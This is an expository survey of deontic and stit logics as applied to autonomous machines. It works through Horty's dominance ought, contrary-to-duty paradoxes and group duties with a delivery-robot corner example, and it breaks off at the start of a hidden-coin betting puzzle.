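# Deontic and stit logics for autonomous agents acting among humans

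## Choices, branching time and the "sees to it that" operator

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. Stit logic, a younger field, studies agency. "Stit" abbreviates "sees to it that", and a stit formula expresses that an agent's choice brings about an outcome, as in "the driver sees to it that the car stops". The philosopher John Horty combined the two fields in his book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), and engineers have since used the combination to write down the duties of robots and self-driving cars.

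A nursing robot or a driverless car has a mission, such as getting from one place to another, and it also has obligations. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) distinguish the mission from the obligations, which constrain how the machine pursues it and can be violated. Whether the machine meets its obligations depends partly on chance and partly on the choices of the people around it. A logic for such machines therefore needs an "ought" that can go unmet and a model of several agents acting at once into an open future.

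### Why obligation is not a kind of necessity

Engineers who verify machines already have good logics for stating what a system will do, but the □ operator in these logics cannot express what a system ought to do. In linear temporal logic, □p means that p holds now and at every later moment, so □ works as a kind of necessity. Every such logic contains the principle □p → p, since what is necessary is true. If □(the car changes lanes) meant "the car ought to change lanes", this principle would mean that every duty is met. These logics also contain the principle that whatever is true is possible, which would mean that whatever happens is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) rejects both readings as plainly false. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain a further problem. If □p stands for a duty, then "□p and not p", which describes an unmet duty, is a contradiction,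 and anything follows from a contradiction. Nobody could use such a logic to work out what an agent should do after breaking a rule.

Ernst Mally's 1926 system, the earliest modern one, ran into this trouble. Logicians soon found that "it ought to be that p" and plain "p" were provably equivalent in it (Pasotti 2015, *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*). Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger later found a way to keep necessity and still allow breaches. They introduced a constant V, for "a violation has occurred", and took p to be obligatory when □(¬p → V). On this definition, it is necessary that a violation has occurred if p is false, but p itself may be false. Whether this explains obligation or just builds it into the constant is still an open question.

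Standard deontic logic, which grew out of Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work, treats obligation as a kind of necessity but drops the principle that whatever is necessary is true. Op means "it ought to be that p". The system adds two axioms and a rule to propositional logic. The axioms are O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) and Op → ¬O¬p, the second of which excludes conflicts of duty, and the rule makes every theorem obligatory. Something is permitted if its negation is not obligatory, written ¬O¬p. Each possible world has a non-empty set of acceptable worlds, and Op is true at a world if p holds in all the worlds acceptable to it. The actual world need not be one of them, so a duty can exist and go unmet. In *Deontic Logic*, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) call "standard" a misnomer because the field has moved on, though the system is still the usual benchmark.

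The field moved on largely because of contrary-to-duty obligations, the ones that arise when somebody has violated another obligation. Roderick Chisholm published the original puzzle in 1963. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, repeat a compact variant that could come from the rules of a holiday cottage:

- There ought to be no dog.
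- If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign.
- If there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign.
- There is a dog.

These sentences are consistent and none follows from the others, but no translation preserves both properties. With d for "there is a dog" and s for "there is a sign", the obvious translation is O¬d, O(¬d → ¬s), d → Os, and d. The prohibition on dogs and the no-sign rule together imply O¬s, while the dog's presence and the sign rule imply Os, which contradicts the axiom against conflicting duties. If the sign rule is instead written O(d → s), to match the form of the no-sign rule, it follows from O¬d alone, because "if there is a dog, there is a sign" is true wherever there is no dog. Any other rule about what to do if there is a dog would follow too. If the no-sign rule is instead written ¬d → O¬s, to match the original sign rule, it follows from d alone.

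A common response is a two-place operator, O(q | p), read "given p, it ought to be that q" and true when the best p-worlds are q-worlds. If a cottage with neither dog nor sign ranks highest, and a dog with a sign ranks above a dog without one, the rules are consistent. But it no longer follows from the conditional rule and the dog's presence that there ought, unconditionally, to be a sign. Many logicians allow that inference only when the dog's presence is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. A bare set of possible worlds doesn't represent the present moment, so it can't distinguish what is settled from what merely happens to be true.

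It has no agents in it either. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas bring out what is missing with four statements about a car:

- The car *will* change lanes. Perhaps it will hit a slippery patch and slide across.
- The car *can* change lanes. It may never do so.
- The car *sees to it that* it changes lanes. The car itself ensures the change.
- The car *ought* to change lanes. It may fail to, by choice or because it is unable.

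No two of these are equivalent. A logic for governing machines among people should use its own operators to distinguish them, without adding a new symbol for each situation.

### A tree of possible futures

Stit logic starts from branching time. A model contains a tree of moments, ordered by an earlier-than relation, in which each moment has a single past but its future may fork. A history is one complete path through the tree, and H_m is the set of all histories that pass through the moment m. A sentence about the future has no truth value at a moment alone, since "there will be a collision" may be true on one history through m and false on another. Formulas are therefore true or false at a pair of a moment and a history, written m/h.

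This gives "settled" an exact sense. A is historically necessary at m, written □A, if A is true at m/h for every history h in H_m. It is historically possible, ◇A, if it is true at m/h for at least one. (The box now ranges over histories through one moment. In the engineers' temporal logic it ranged over moments along one history.)

Trees alone remove some of the difficulty of contrary-to-duty cases. The course slides *Logics of agency* (2018) use an example that goes back to Richmond Thomason. A man ought to board a plane to visit his aunt, and if he stays at home he ought to phone her to say so. Boarding has value 10, staying and phoning 4, and staying without phoning 0. Before the plane leaves, all three histories are open, the best is the one where he boards, and he has no duty to phone. Once the plane has gone, only the other two remain, and he ought to phone. The two oughts do not conflict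 because they hold at different moments. Pigozzi and van der Torre warn that this solution is partial, since the example of the dog and its sign has no before and after, and adding time or more agents can distract from the core of the puzzle.

Suppose now that a delivery robot reaches a blind corner in a corridor at the same moment as a person coming the other way. The robot can go or wait. The person can cross or stop. Neither can see what the other is doing, and each combination leads to one history with a value:

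| | Person crosses | Person stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | −100 | 10 |
| **Robot waits** | 8 | 6 |

If the robot goes while the person crosses, they collide. If it goes while the person stops, it rounds the corner without delay, which is the best of the four outcomes. If it waits while the person crosses, the person gets through and the delay is small. If both wait, both lose time needlessly. The numbers are values of whole histories, and they are the same for the robot and the person because Horty's models give each history a single value for all its agents.

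Stit theory adds choices to this tree. At each moment, every agent has a set of actions, and each action is the set of histories still possible once the agent has chosen it. An agent's actions at m partition H_m, meaning they do not overlap and together cover every history through m. If we label the four histories by what the robot and the person do, the robot's action "go" is the set {go/cross, go/stop} and its action "wait" is {wait/cross, wait/stop}. The person's actions partition the same four histories into "cross", which is {go/cross, wait/cross}, and "stop", which is {go/stop, wait/stop}. By acting, an agent narrows the future down to one such set, and other agents and chance determine which history in the set comes about.

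An agent may also have only one action, which contains all of H_m. In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Belnap (1991) suspects that most people are in this position most of the time and is sure that people who are asleep are in it.

One of Belnap's two conditions on choices is "no choice between undivided histories". Two histories are undivided at m if they share some moment later than m, and in that case every action at m must contain both or neither. Suppose the robot goes, the person stops, and the corridor forks ten metres past the corner. The history where the robot then turns left and the history where it turns right are undivided at the corner, so the robot cannot choose between them until it reaches the fork.

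The other condition is the independence of agents, which Belnap calls "Something Happens". Any combination of actions, one for each agent, must have at least one history in common, so no agent's choice can make another agent's simultaneous choice impossible. The corner example satisfies this condition because each of the four combinations has its own history. The condition is harder to defend when two agents try to occupy the same patch of floor.

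Independence implies that if one agent, whether human or machine, can guarantee A, no other agent can guarantee not-A at the same moment. Otherwise the two agents' actions would share a history on which A was both true and false.

### Seeing to it

The simplest stit operator is cstit, where the "c" stands for Brian Chellas. The formula [α cstit: A] is true at m/h if A is true on every history in the action that α performs at m/h. In set notation, let K be the action of α that contains h, and let |A|_m be the set of histories through m on which A holds. Then α sees to it that A exactly when K ⊆ |A|_m. In that case, A is true whatever other agents do and however chance events turn out.

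Whatever an agent sees to is true, so [α cstit: A] → A always holds. The converse does not, which distinguishes what an agent does from what merely happens. Ability can be expressed as ◇[α cstit: A], which means that α has some action that guarantees A. *Logics of agency* uses this formula for an agent's power. It is stronger than ◇A, which requires only that A might come about, perhaps by luck.

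One awkward feature of the operator is that α sees to anything that is settled. If A is settled, it holds on all histories through the moment, and therefore on all histories in whatever action α performs. For example, every driver sees to it that two plus two is four and that yesterday's rain fell. Chellas's early operator had the same property. In *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (1992), he looked back at the theory he had proposed more than twenty years before and found such results "difficult to believe".

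The deliberative operator, dstit, removes them by adding a negative condition. [α dstit: A] is true at m/h if K ⊆ |A|_m and |A|_m ≠ H_m, which means that the action guarantees A and A was not already inevitable. It is equivalent to [α cstit: A] ∧ ¬□A. An agent can therefore see to A, in the dstit sense, without seeing to everything A entails. To adapt an illustration of Belnap's, a nurse who makes sure that a wounded patient gets a bandage has not thereby made sure that anyone is wounded. Under cstit, the nurse would have made sure of both. But cstit has the simpler logic, because it behaves like an ordinary necessity operator. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep both operators in their language.

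Belnap traces the idea behind these operators to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. Kanger wrote "sees to it that" inside an ought-formula in 1957, and at the end of the 1960s Chellas gave what Belnap considers the first explicit semantics. It relied on a relation to worlds "under the control of" the agent, and Belnap complained that nobody had made this relation clear. Lennart Åqvist then proposed trees like those used in game theory, and Belnap and Michael Perloff built their stit operator on such a tree in 1988.

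In their version, a stit statement is true now if an earlier choice by the agent guaranteed the present fact, and if the fact could still have failed to come about at that earlier point. Franz von Kutschera in 1986, and later Horty, evaluated the operator at the moment of choice, which gave dstit. This is more useful for a machine that has to decide what to do next.

Two features of stit logic affect its use for machines. First, it does not name actions. In dynamic logic, its main rival, "brake" is a term of the language, whereas stit logic identifies an action by who performs it and what it brings about, as Broersen and colleagues explain. Belnap saw an advantage in working with sentences because, unlike actions, they have negations. Second, the definitions leave out intention. An agent needs only a set of options at each moment, so the formalism applies to a robot without any claim about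 the robot's mind. Belnap himself distinguished the agency he was studying from the "mechanical action" of programs and starter motors. Later authors extended the formalism by treating controllers as stit agents.

These operators distinguish three statements about the car. Let L be "the car changes lanes at some later moment". "The car will change lanes" is L, which is true or false at m/h. "The car can see to it that it changes lanes" is ◇[car cstit: L], and "the car sees to it that it changes lanes" is [car cstit: L]. The slippery patch gives a history on which L is true and [car cstit: L] is false.

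### What the robot can guarantee alone

Let C be "the robot and the person collide at this corner". Of the four histories, C holds only on go/cross.

If the robot waits, there is no collision whatever the person does. C is false on both histories in that action, so [robot cstit: ¬C] is true on wait/cross and on wait/stop. The dstit version is also true there, because a collision was possible. Since the robot has the option to wait, ◇[robot cstit: ¬C] is true at the moment on every history. So even on the history where the robot goes and hits somebody, it is true that it could have guaranteed safety.

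If the robot goes, whether a collision occurs depends on the person. On go/stop no collision occurs, but [robot cstit: ¬C] is false, because the robot's action also contains go/cross. The person sees to it that no collision occurs by stopping. On go/cross a collision occurs, but neither party alone sees to it, because each party's action was compatible with safe passage. Only the two as a group, whose joint action is the overlap of their choices, see to it that C.

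A robot that goes round the corner does not see to it that there is a collision, but it does refrain from ruling one out. Stit logics usually express refraining by nesting the operator. Here [robot dstit: ¬[robot dstit: ¬C]] is true when the robot goes, which means that the robot sees to it that it does not see to it that there is no collision. The formula holds because the robot fails to guarantee safety on both histories where it goes and succeeds on both where it waits.

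The robot also cannot secure some good outcomes. For example, it gets round the corner promptly and safely only on go/stop. This outcome is possible, so ◇ applies to it, but no action of the robot guarantees it.

How much an agent can guarantee depends on the model. The robot at the corner has a safe option because the example assumes that nobody walks into a stationary robot. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model a car on a highway. From nearly every state in their model, another driver's reckless move can cause a crash, so none of the car's actions in those states guarantees that it will never be in one. They call avoiding collisions a group task.

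This affects how to phrase a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "Jane ought not to light the candle", which only forbids Jane to light it, with "Jane ought to bring it about that the candle is not lit", which also requires her to keep everybody else from lighting it, perhaps by locking the candle away. The duty of a vehicle not to cause collisions differs in the same way from a duty to ensure there are none, and only stit operators inside the ought show the difference. Belnap went further and held that the object of an obligation is always a stit sentence, which Paul McNamara, among others, has questioned.

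The values rank histories, but the robot at the corner chooses between sets of histories, and the set "go" contains both the best history and the worst. The values alone therefore don't settle whether the robot ought to go or wait. That requires a rule for ranking actions based on the ranking of histories, and Horty uses the dominance ought.

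## Thought experiments about what an agent ought to do

Philosophers test definitions of obligation on small invented cases. They describe a choice, draw it as a tree with a value on each history, work out which duties the definition implies, and compare these with what people would ordinarily say the agent ought to do. One clear mismatch can be enough to reject a definition, but agreement is weaker evidence because the definition may still fail on the next case.

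### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

The simplest proposal is that "α ought to do A" means "it ought to be that α does A". Deontic logicians call this the Meinong–Chisholm reduction. To state it exactly in stit logic, let OA be true at a moment if A holds on all the highest-valued histories through that moment. Then agent α ought to see to it that A if O[α cstit: A] is true.

The reduction gives the right answer in some awkward cases. *Logics of agency* retells one of Horty's, in which Karen has $10,000 and offers it for a horse priced at $15,000. On the only best history the owner accepts, so it ought to be that Karen becomes $10,000 poorer. She could guarantee that by throwing the money away, but surely she has no duty to guarantee it. The reduction implies no such duty, because on the best history she makes an offer, and an offer doesn't guarantee that she becomes poorer.

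Peter Geach had a different complaint. Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so if it ought to be that Fred dances with Ginger, Ginger seems to have the same duty towards Fred. Horty replied that "Fred sees to it that they dance" differs from "Fred and Ginger dance", and that the first can be what ought to be even if "Ginger sees to it that they dance" is not. In a review of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Paul McNamara finds this reply odd because Ginger can always refuse, so Fred can't guarantee a dance.

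Horty argues that a gambling example defeats the reduction. An agent has five dollars and can keep them or stake them on a bet that pays ten or nothing. Each history's value is the number of dollars she ends up with, so the two histories where she gambles have values 10 and 0, and the two where she doesn't both have value 5. The only best history is the one where she gambles and wins. Since she gambles in that history, O[α cstit: she gambles] is true, and by the reduction she ought to gamble. Very few people would accept that conclusion, which holds even if the chance of winning is one in a million. Bartha (2002), in another review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, calls it "doubly strange" that the conclusion holds whatever the odds.

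The reduction also misses some duties. Suppose the bet can at best return the stake, so that gambling yields either 5 or 0, while refraining yields a sure 5. Gambling is then pointless, but the reduction yields no duty to refrain, because one of the best histories still contains a gamble.

Bartha raises a difficulty with the gambling example. If the bookie's money counts as much as the gambler's, the total is the same on every history, so no history is better than the others. But the example is easy to repair. Bartha replaces the bet with a choice between banning and allowing research that might bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster.

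McNamara questions an unstated step in the argument, which treats gambling as something that ought to be because winning requires it. Many philosophers doubt that whatever is necessary for a good state of affairs ought itself to be. Someone who shares this doubt can keep the reduction and reject the account of "it ought to be that", but would then need a better account. Most researchers have preferred to follow Horty in ranking actions directly.

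### The dominance ought

The most cautious way to rank actions is to count one as at least as good as another if every history in the first is at least as good as every history in the second. By this test, neither {10, 0} nor {5, 5} is at least as good as the other, so the gambler has no duty either way.

Comparing actions by their whole sets of outcomes is too cautious when other agents are involved. In an example from *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, a student can study or slack while an administrator picks a hard or an easy examiner. Studying leads to a better result than slacking with either examiner. But a student who studies and gets the hard examiner does worse than one who slacks and gets the easy one, so comparing whole sets doesn't rank studying above slacking, even though the student should obviously study.

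Horty therefore compares actions state by state. A state, for agent α, is a combination of choices by all the other agents. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) likens it to a state of nature, since α has no influence over it. The definitions then run as follows:

- Action K′ is at least as good as K if, in every state S, each history in K′ ∩ S has at least the value of each history in K ∩ S.
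- K′ dominates K if K′ is at least as good as K and K is not at least as good as K′.
- An action of α is undominated if no other action of α dominates it.
- α ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[α cstit: A], if K ⊆ |A|_m for every undominated action K.

The last clause defines the dominance ought, which is the basis of Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU). In the exam case, studying dominates slacking, so the student ought to study. In the gambling case, the agent still has no duty.

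If α has finitely many actions, at least one is undominated. That action guarantees whatever α ought to see to, so "ought" implies "can". No action guarantees both A and not-A, so one agent's duties never conflict. Two agents' duties don't conflict either. If α ought to see to A and β ought to see to not-A, some undominated action of α shares a history with an undominated action of β, by the independence of agents, and both A and not-A would be true on that history.

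The short definition fails when there are infinitely many actions and each is slightly worse than the next. No action is then undominated, so the definition implies that the agent ought to see to everything, including contradictions. Horty's full definition requires that for each action that doesn't guarantee A, there is a better action that does, and that every action at least as good as that better one also guarantees A. Models of machines usually have finitely many actions, so the short definition is enough for them.

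Because cstit lets an agent see to anything settled, the dominance ought makes everything settled a duty. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) sets out conditions that would exclude this. A duty might have to be violable, so that its opposite is possible, or refrainable, so that the agent itself can choose not to fulfil it. Violability alone is too weak, since it would allow a duty to cause a lunar eclipse, which an agent can easily violate but can't fulfil. The agent must also be able to comply.

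Random variation also removes duties, because a coin toss is not an agent's choice and so does not divide histories into states. Suppose that in every state one route has value 7 or 9 and another 6 or 8, depending on luck. The first route does not dominate the second, although it looks better, because its 7 is below the second's 8. McNamara points out that an action whose value varies with luck isn't even at least as good as itself. This does not directly affect the ought, which depends only on whether one action dominates another.

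### The verdict at the blind corner

At the blind corner, if the person crosses, waiting is worth 8 to the robot and going is worth −100. If the person stops, waiting is worth 6 and going is worth 10, so neither action dominates the other. Since "go" is undominated and a collision happens on one of its histories, the robot has no duty to see to it that there is no collision, and no duty to wait.

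Making the collision worse does not change what the robot ought to do, however badly the person would be hurt. Even if the collision's value falls to minus one million, the comparison in each state comes out the same way, because dominance uses only the order of the values. Removing the four-point loss from delay does change it. If the value when both wait rises from 6 to 10, waiting is as good as going in that state and better in the other, so the robot ought to wait.

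This at least improves on the Meinong–Chisholm reduction. Under that reduction, the robot ought to go, because in the best history the robot goes and the person stops.

McNamara thinks such cases expose a general weakness in the dominance account of ought. Suppose someone has promised to be somewhere and can only get there by driving. Another driver might run a red light and kill him, which can't happen if he stays at home. Driving therefore doesn't dominate staying, and the account implies that he has no duty to keep the appointment. Since other people can spoil almost any plan, McNamara expects the account to yield "far too few dominance oughts".

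Horty answers that he was describing choice under uncertainty, where the agent has no probabilities. He thought probabilities of other people's free choices were often unavailable or even meaningless. McNamara grants that Horty may be right about what is reasonable for somebody who knows only what is in the model. But he objects that people ordinarily rely on more than that, though they seldom have probabilities for it either.

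Pigozzi and van der Torre mention two bolder rules that do without probabilities. Maximin picks the action with the best worst case, which at the corner is waiting (6 against −100). Minimal regret picks the action whose largest possible shortfall, compared with the best alternative in the same state, is smallest. The robot's largest shortfall is 4 if it waits and 108 if it goes, so it should wait. Under both rules, McNamara should also stay at home, assuming that death is worse than a missed appointment. The driver and the robot each have a risky action with the best possible outcome and a safe one with a modest outcome, yet most people would want the driver to set off and the robot to wait. The main difference between the two cases is how likely an accident is. Waiting at the corner has the higher expected value when the chance of the person crossing is above 1 in 28, and logics such as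 the one in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) build on rankings by expected value.

So DAU can defensibly yield no duty here, as long as nobody takes this as permission. An action that dominates another has at least as high an expected value whatever the probabilities of the states, so the duties DAU does yield are safe. But it misses other duties. A robot in a real corridor is rarely in total ignorance, since its builders can count how often people cross, and a model without this information leaves out the robot's reason to wait.

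Trusting other agents can sometimes settle what an agent ought to do when dominance alone does not. *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (Bentzen, 2009) describes a victim held up by a criminal while a hero decides whether to help. The best outcome is that the victim resists and the hero helps, and the worst is that the victim resists alone. Helping dominates for the hero, but neither of the victim's actions dominates the other, so the victim has no duty. If he trusts the hero not to choose a dominated action, however, he can rule out the states where no help comes, and then resisting dominates. The same step would get McNamara to his appointment in a model where nobody gains by running a red light. It does not help in the corner example, because the person there has no dominated action to rule out.

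### Permission and two kinds of prohibition

DAU keeps the standard definition of permission, which logicians call weak permission, so P[α cstit: A] abbreviates ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A]. Such a permission holds exactly when some undominated action of α leaves A possible, meaning the action contains a history on which A is true.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain P[α cstit: A] as meaning that α can ensure A without violating any obligation, but the formula can be true even when α cannot ensure A. At the corner, P[robot cstit: the robot and the person collide] is true because "go" is undominated and leaves a collision possible, although no action of the robot guarantees one. Expressing what Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe requires the nested formula ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]], which is true exactly when some undominated action guarantees A. An engineer who takes the plain formula to imply ability will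 find permissions that the machine has no way to use.

Prohibition also comes in two forms: a duty to ensure that A does not happen, ⊙[α cstit: ¬A], and a duty to refrain from ensuring A, ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: A]]. When A is inevitable, only the second duty holds. The first fails because nobody can prevent A, and the second holds trivially because nobody can see to something inevitable in the dstit sense.

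Neither form gives a sensible rule at the corner. The dominance comparison showed that the robot has no duty to prevent the collision. It does have a duty not to ensure one, but it cannot ensure a collision alone, so it complies whatever it does, even if it runs somebody over.

McNamara illustrates this emptiness with an example in which he fires a gun at someone and hits them. A gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course, though none did. Since no choice of his guaranteed the hit, he did not see to it that the bullet struck, which he thinks "smacks of getting away with murder". A defender of stit can answer that the gunman did fail to ensure the victim's safety, and that a prohibition on harm should require agents to ensure that no harm occurs. But then any action that leaves even a remote possibility of harm violates the prohibition, and on a crowded street an agent may have no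 action that complies. The ordinary idea of making harm likely falls between ensuring harm and failing to rule it out, and stit logic cannot express it without probabilities.

### Two drivers, and what groups ought to do

Horty's best-known case with several agents has two drivers heading towards each other on a one-lane road. Each must swerve or continue, with no time to signal. If exactly one swerves, they pass safely (value 1). If neither swerves, they collide (value 0), and if both swerve, they also collide (value 0) because there is only one direction to swerve in. For each driver, swerving is better if the other continues and continuing is better if the other swerves, so neither driver has a duty to swerve or a duty to continue.

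After a crash in which both drivers continued, one of them may say, "I ought to have swerved," and this also seems true. Horty accounts for it with a second operator, the orthodox ought, which evaluates an action against what the other driver in fact did. On the history where both continue, each driver ought, in this sense, to have swerved. The dominance ought evaluates a choice at the moment it is made, while the orthodox ought evaluates it in light of the outcome. Horty holds that a driver can regret the choice without deserving blame for it, because either choice could have led to a collision.

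This excuse does not apply at the corner, where going could have led to a collision but the robot had a safe alternative. DAU still treats the two cases alike, because neither contains a dominated action.

The drivers do have a duty as a pair. Horty extends the definitions to groups by treating a group's joint choices as its actions and the choices of everybody outside it as the states. The two drivers have two undominated joint actions, and exactly one driver swerves in each, so the pair ought to see to it that they pass safely. Neither driver individually has any part of this duty. They lack a convention about who gives way, which traffic rules provide.

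Party examples from Ruhr University Bochum show how loosely individual and group duties connect. Two hosts can each invite guest A, invite guest B or do nothing, and the result is best if they invite different people. Each ought to invite A or B, and together they ought to invite both. If both invite A, each has met his own duty but the group has failed to meet its duty. A group can also meet its duty when its members violate theirs. Suppose a host will be pleased if either of two guests brings wine, and just as pleased if one brings snacks and the other beer. Each guest ought to bring wine, because that pleases the host whatever the other brings. If one brings snacks and the other beer, both have violated their individual duties, but the group has met its duty.

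At the corner, the best joint action is for the robot to go and the person to stop, which has value 10. So the robot and the person, as a group, ought to avoid a collision and ought to do so by letting the robot through first. Who should give way depends on the values the designers assign. If they had assigned 11 instead of 8 to the history where the robot waits and the person crosses, the group ought to let the person through first.

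Bartha also objects that a single set of values cannot represent a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent's own interest leads to a result that both dislike. Other authors have given each agent its own values. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, reports a game in which one agent has two left shoes, the other has two right shoes, and each decides how many to give away. Each gets 2 if both keep everything, and 3 if each gives one shoe away. If one agent gives a shoe away and the other keeps both, the giver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Keeping everything dominates, so each agent ought to do it, but both would do better if both violated this duty. A delivery company's robot and the people in its way may well be in such a game.

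### Conditional duties and repair

Conditional obligation restricts the comparison to the histories where a condition holds. To evaluate ⊙([α cstit: A]/φ), we compare the actions of α that contain at least one φ-history, state by state, ignoring every history where φ is false, and check whether every undominated action guarantees A. At the corner, given that the person crosses, waiting dominates, so under that condition the robot ought to prevent a collision. Given that the person stops, the robot ought to go.

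An agent can have the same duty under each of two exhaustive conditions without having that duty unconditionally. In another of Horty's cases, with numbers in the Bochum notes, a student gets 4 for studying and passing, 0 for studying and failing, 6 for slacking and passing, and 2 for slacking and failing. She ought to slack given that she passes, and also given that she fails. It would be a mistake to conclude that she ought to slack, because studying makes passing more likely. DAU avoids the mistake because passing is not another agent's choice, so it isn't a state, and slacking therefore does not dominate studying.

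The protection depends on the assumption that other agents choose independently. A pedestrian who sees a car speed up and steps back is responding to the car, and so is more like the exam result than like the person round the corner. Comparing the car's actions state by state would then repeat the student's mistake of ignoring how an action affects the state.

Conditional duties also handle obligations of repair when the breach and the repair are simultaneous. The earlier case of the man who misses his flight and then ought to phone his aunt did not need them, because his duty changes as time passes. Shea-Blymyer gives the example of a cottage that must have no fence, but must have a white one if it has any. If no fence has value 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7, the owner ought to have no fence and, given a fence, ought to have a white one. Both statements are true even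 on a history where the owner is putting up a green fence. Bentzen suggests the same treatment for the "gentle murderer", who ought not to kill but, if he kills, ought to do it gently.

The treatment fails when the fence is unavoidable. If every history contains a fence, every undominated action guarantees one, so the owner ought to see to it that there is a fence. The ban no longer holds, and nothing marks the fence as a violation. Shea-Blymyer counts this against DAU because people can reason about norms they cannot meet. One reply is that the breach occurred earlier, when the owner could still have left the fence out. This works for owners who built the fence but not for those who bought it with the cottage. A rule-based logic could instead explicitly release the owner from the ban, but Shea-Blymyer notes the worry that this would make violations indistinguishable from exceptions.

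### The agent who will not follow through

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter ask whether Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and accepting and writing the review has a value of 10. But if he accepts, he will in fact keep putting it off, purely out of habit, and never write it, which has a value of 0. If he declines, someone less competent will write the review, for a value of 5. Horty adds a fourth history, in which the professor declines but writes a review anyway, with a value of 4.

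Possibilists say he ought to accept, because the best he can do is accept and then write. Actualists say he ought not to, because if he accepted, he would not in fact write. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, observes that the actualist answer follows from ordinary consequentialism, on which an act is obligatory if its outcome would be better than the outcome of not doing it. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, trace the dispute to an argument in deontic logic that utilitarianism was incoherent. They also discuss securitism, on which the agent ought to do the best that his present intentions would secure.

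Actualism seems to let people escape a duty by being unreliable, while possibilism seems to recommend the step that leads to the worst result. A possibilist can reply that the agent's friends should advise him to decline, but that what they should advise doesn't determine his duty.

Horty represents the possibilist view by ranking strategies, which fix an action at each of several moments. The best strategy is to accept and then write, so the professor ought to accept. If we look at the first moment alone, accepting leads to an outcome worth 10 or 0, and declining to one worth 5 or 4. Neither action dominates, so he has no duty to accept, but he also lacks the duty to decline that actualists wanted. This is because he is gambling on his own later conduct in the model, whereas in the story that conduct is known.

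Conditional obligation fits the case better. Given that he will not write the review, accepting is worth 0 and declining is worth 5, so under that condition he ought to decline. He may still have a duty to follow the whole strategy of accepting and writing, and much of the disagreement may be over which of these two obligations answers the question "ought he to accept?". Engineers can often easily check whether a controller will fail to finish what it starts. If they know that a car's software abandons every overtaking manoeuvre halfway, they have good reason to stop it from starting one.

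### Mail the letter or burn it

Ross's paradox is that, in standard deontic logic, if you ought to mail a letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. The same follows in DAU, because if all undominated actions guarantee that the letter is mailed, they all guarantee that it is mailed or burnt. Using dstit inside the ought does not block this inference, as long as it was possible to leave the letter on the table.

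The usual reply is that the inference is harmless and only sounds wrong. In English, "You ought to mail it or burn it" suggests that either will do, but the formula does not imply this. Someone who burns the letter still violates the duty to mail it. Tests of a machine's behaviour should therefore use its strongest duties, because a robot that burns the letter would pass a test of the weaker duty to mail or burn it.

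Sven Danielsson proposed blocking the step by restricting the rule that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, argues that this restriction does not solve the paradox.

Permission has a matching puzzle in which people want an inference that the logic lacks. A listener normally takes "You may take the stairs or the lift" to mean that each is allowed. Weak permission does not support this free-choice reading, since some undominated action may leave "stairs or lift" possible even when every undominated action rules out the lift. Adding the inference as an axiom would permit far too much. If taking the stairs is permitted, the definition also permits taking the stairs or burning down the building, and the new axiom would then permit burning down the building.

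Strong permission is an attempt to do better. On one version, A is strongly permitted if every way of bringing it about is acceptable, which in stit terms means that every action that guarantees A is undominated. (Lawyers also use the term for what a rule expressly allows rather than merely fails to forbid.) Free choice then follows, because every way of taking the lift is a way of taking the stairs or the lift. But strong permission to turn left also includes permission to turn left into a cyclist, so in practice almost nothing is strongly permitted unless its description lists every precaution.

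Bentzen treats Ross's paradox as a problem for stit theory itself, which he thinks arises because the theory describes actions only by their results. In ordinary speech, "must" and "may" apply to types of action, such as mailing or swimming. He therefore attaches the deontic operators to action types.

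## Puzzles about obligation when the agent lacks knowledge

The dominance ought allows for ignorance of what other agents are choosing at the same moment. But it takes everything that happened earlier as given, whether or not the agent knows about it. Suppose a person stepped into the corridor two seconds ago, round the corner from the robot. The robot's duty depends on that fact, which the robot does not know, so it cannot work out what its duty is.

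### Knowledge in a stit model

Logicians add knowledge to stit models with a relation between situations, where a situation is a moment/history pair. Two situations are indistinguishable for agent α, written m/h ∼ m′/h′, if α cannot tell them apart using its information. The relation divides all situations into groups whose members α cannot tell apart. The formula K_αA, "α knows that A", is true at m/h if A is true at every situation in the same group as m/h. Since m/h belongs to its own group, an agent can only know what is true, so a robot with good evidence for something false does not know it.

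This operator lets us separate two kinds of ability. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, describe an agent who has to pick the queen of diamonds from a face-down deck. One of her actions picks it, so ◇[α cstit: A] is true, but she does not know which action that is. They say she has the causal ability but lacks the epistemic one.

An agent α *knowingly* sees to A if K_α[α cstit: A] is true, meaning that α's action guarantees A in every situation α cannot distinguish from the actual one. Agents do most things unknowingly. For example, sending an email brings about many things the sender is not aware of (Broersen 2009, *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*).

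### Three bets on a hidden coin

Horty devised three puzzles to show that it is not enough to add K to the dominance ought. In all of them, one agent puts a coin on a table, heads or tails up, and hides it. A second agent, α, may then bet heads, bet tails or make no bet. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, give the payoffs in euros:

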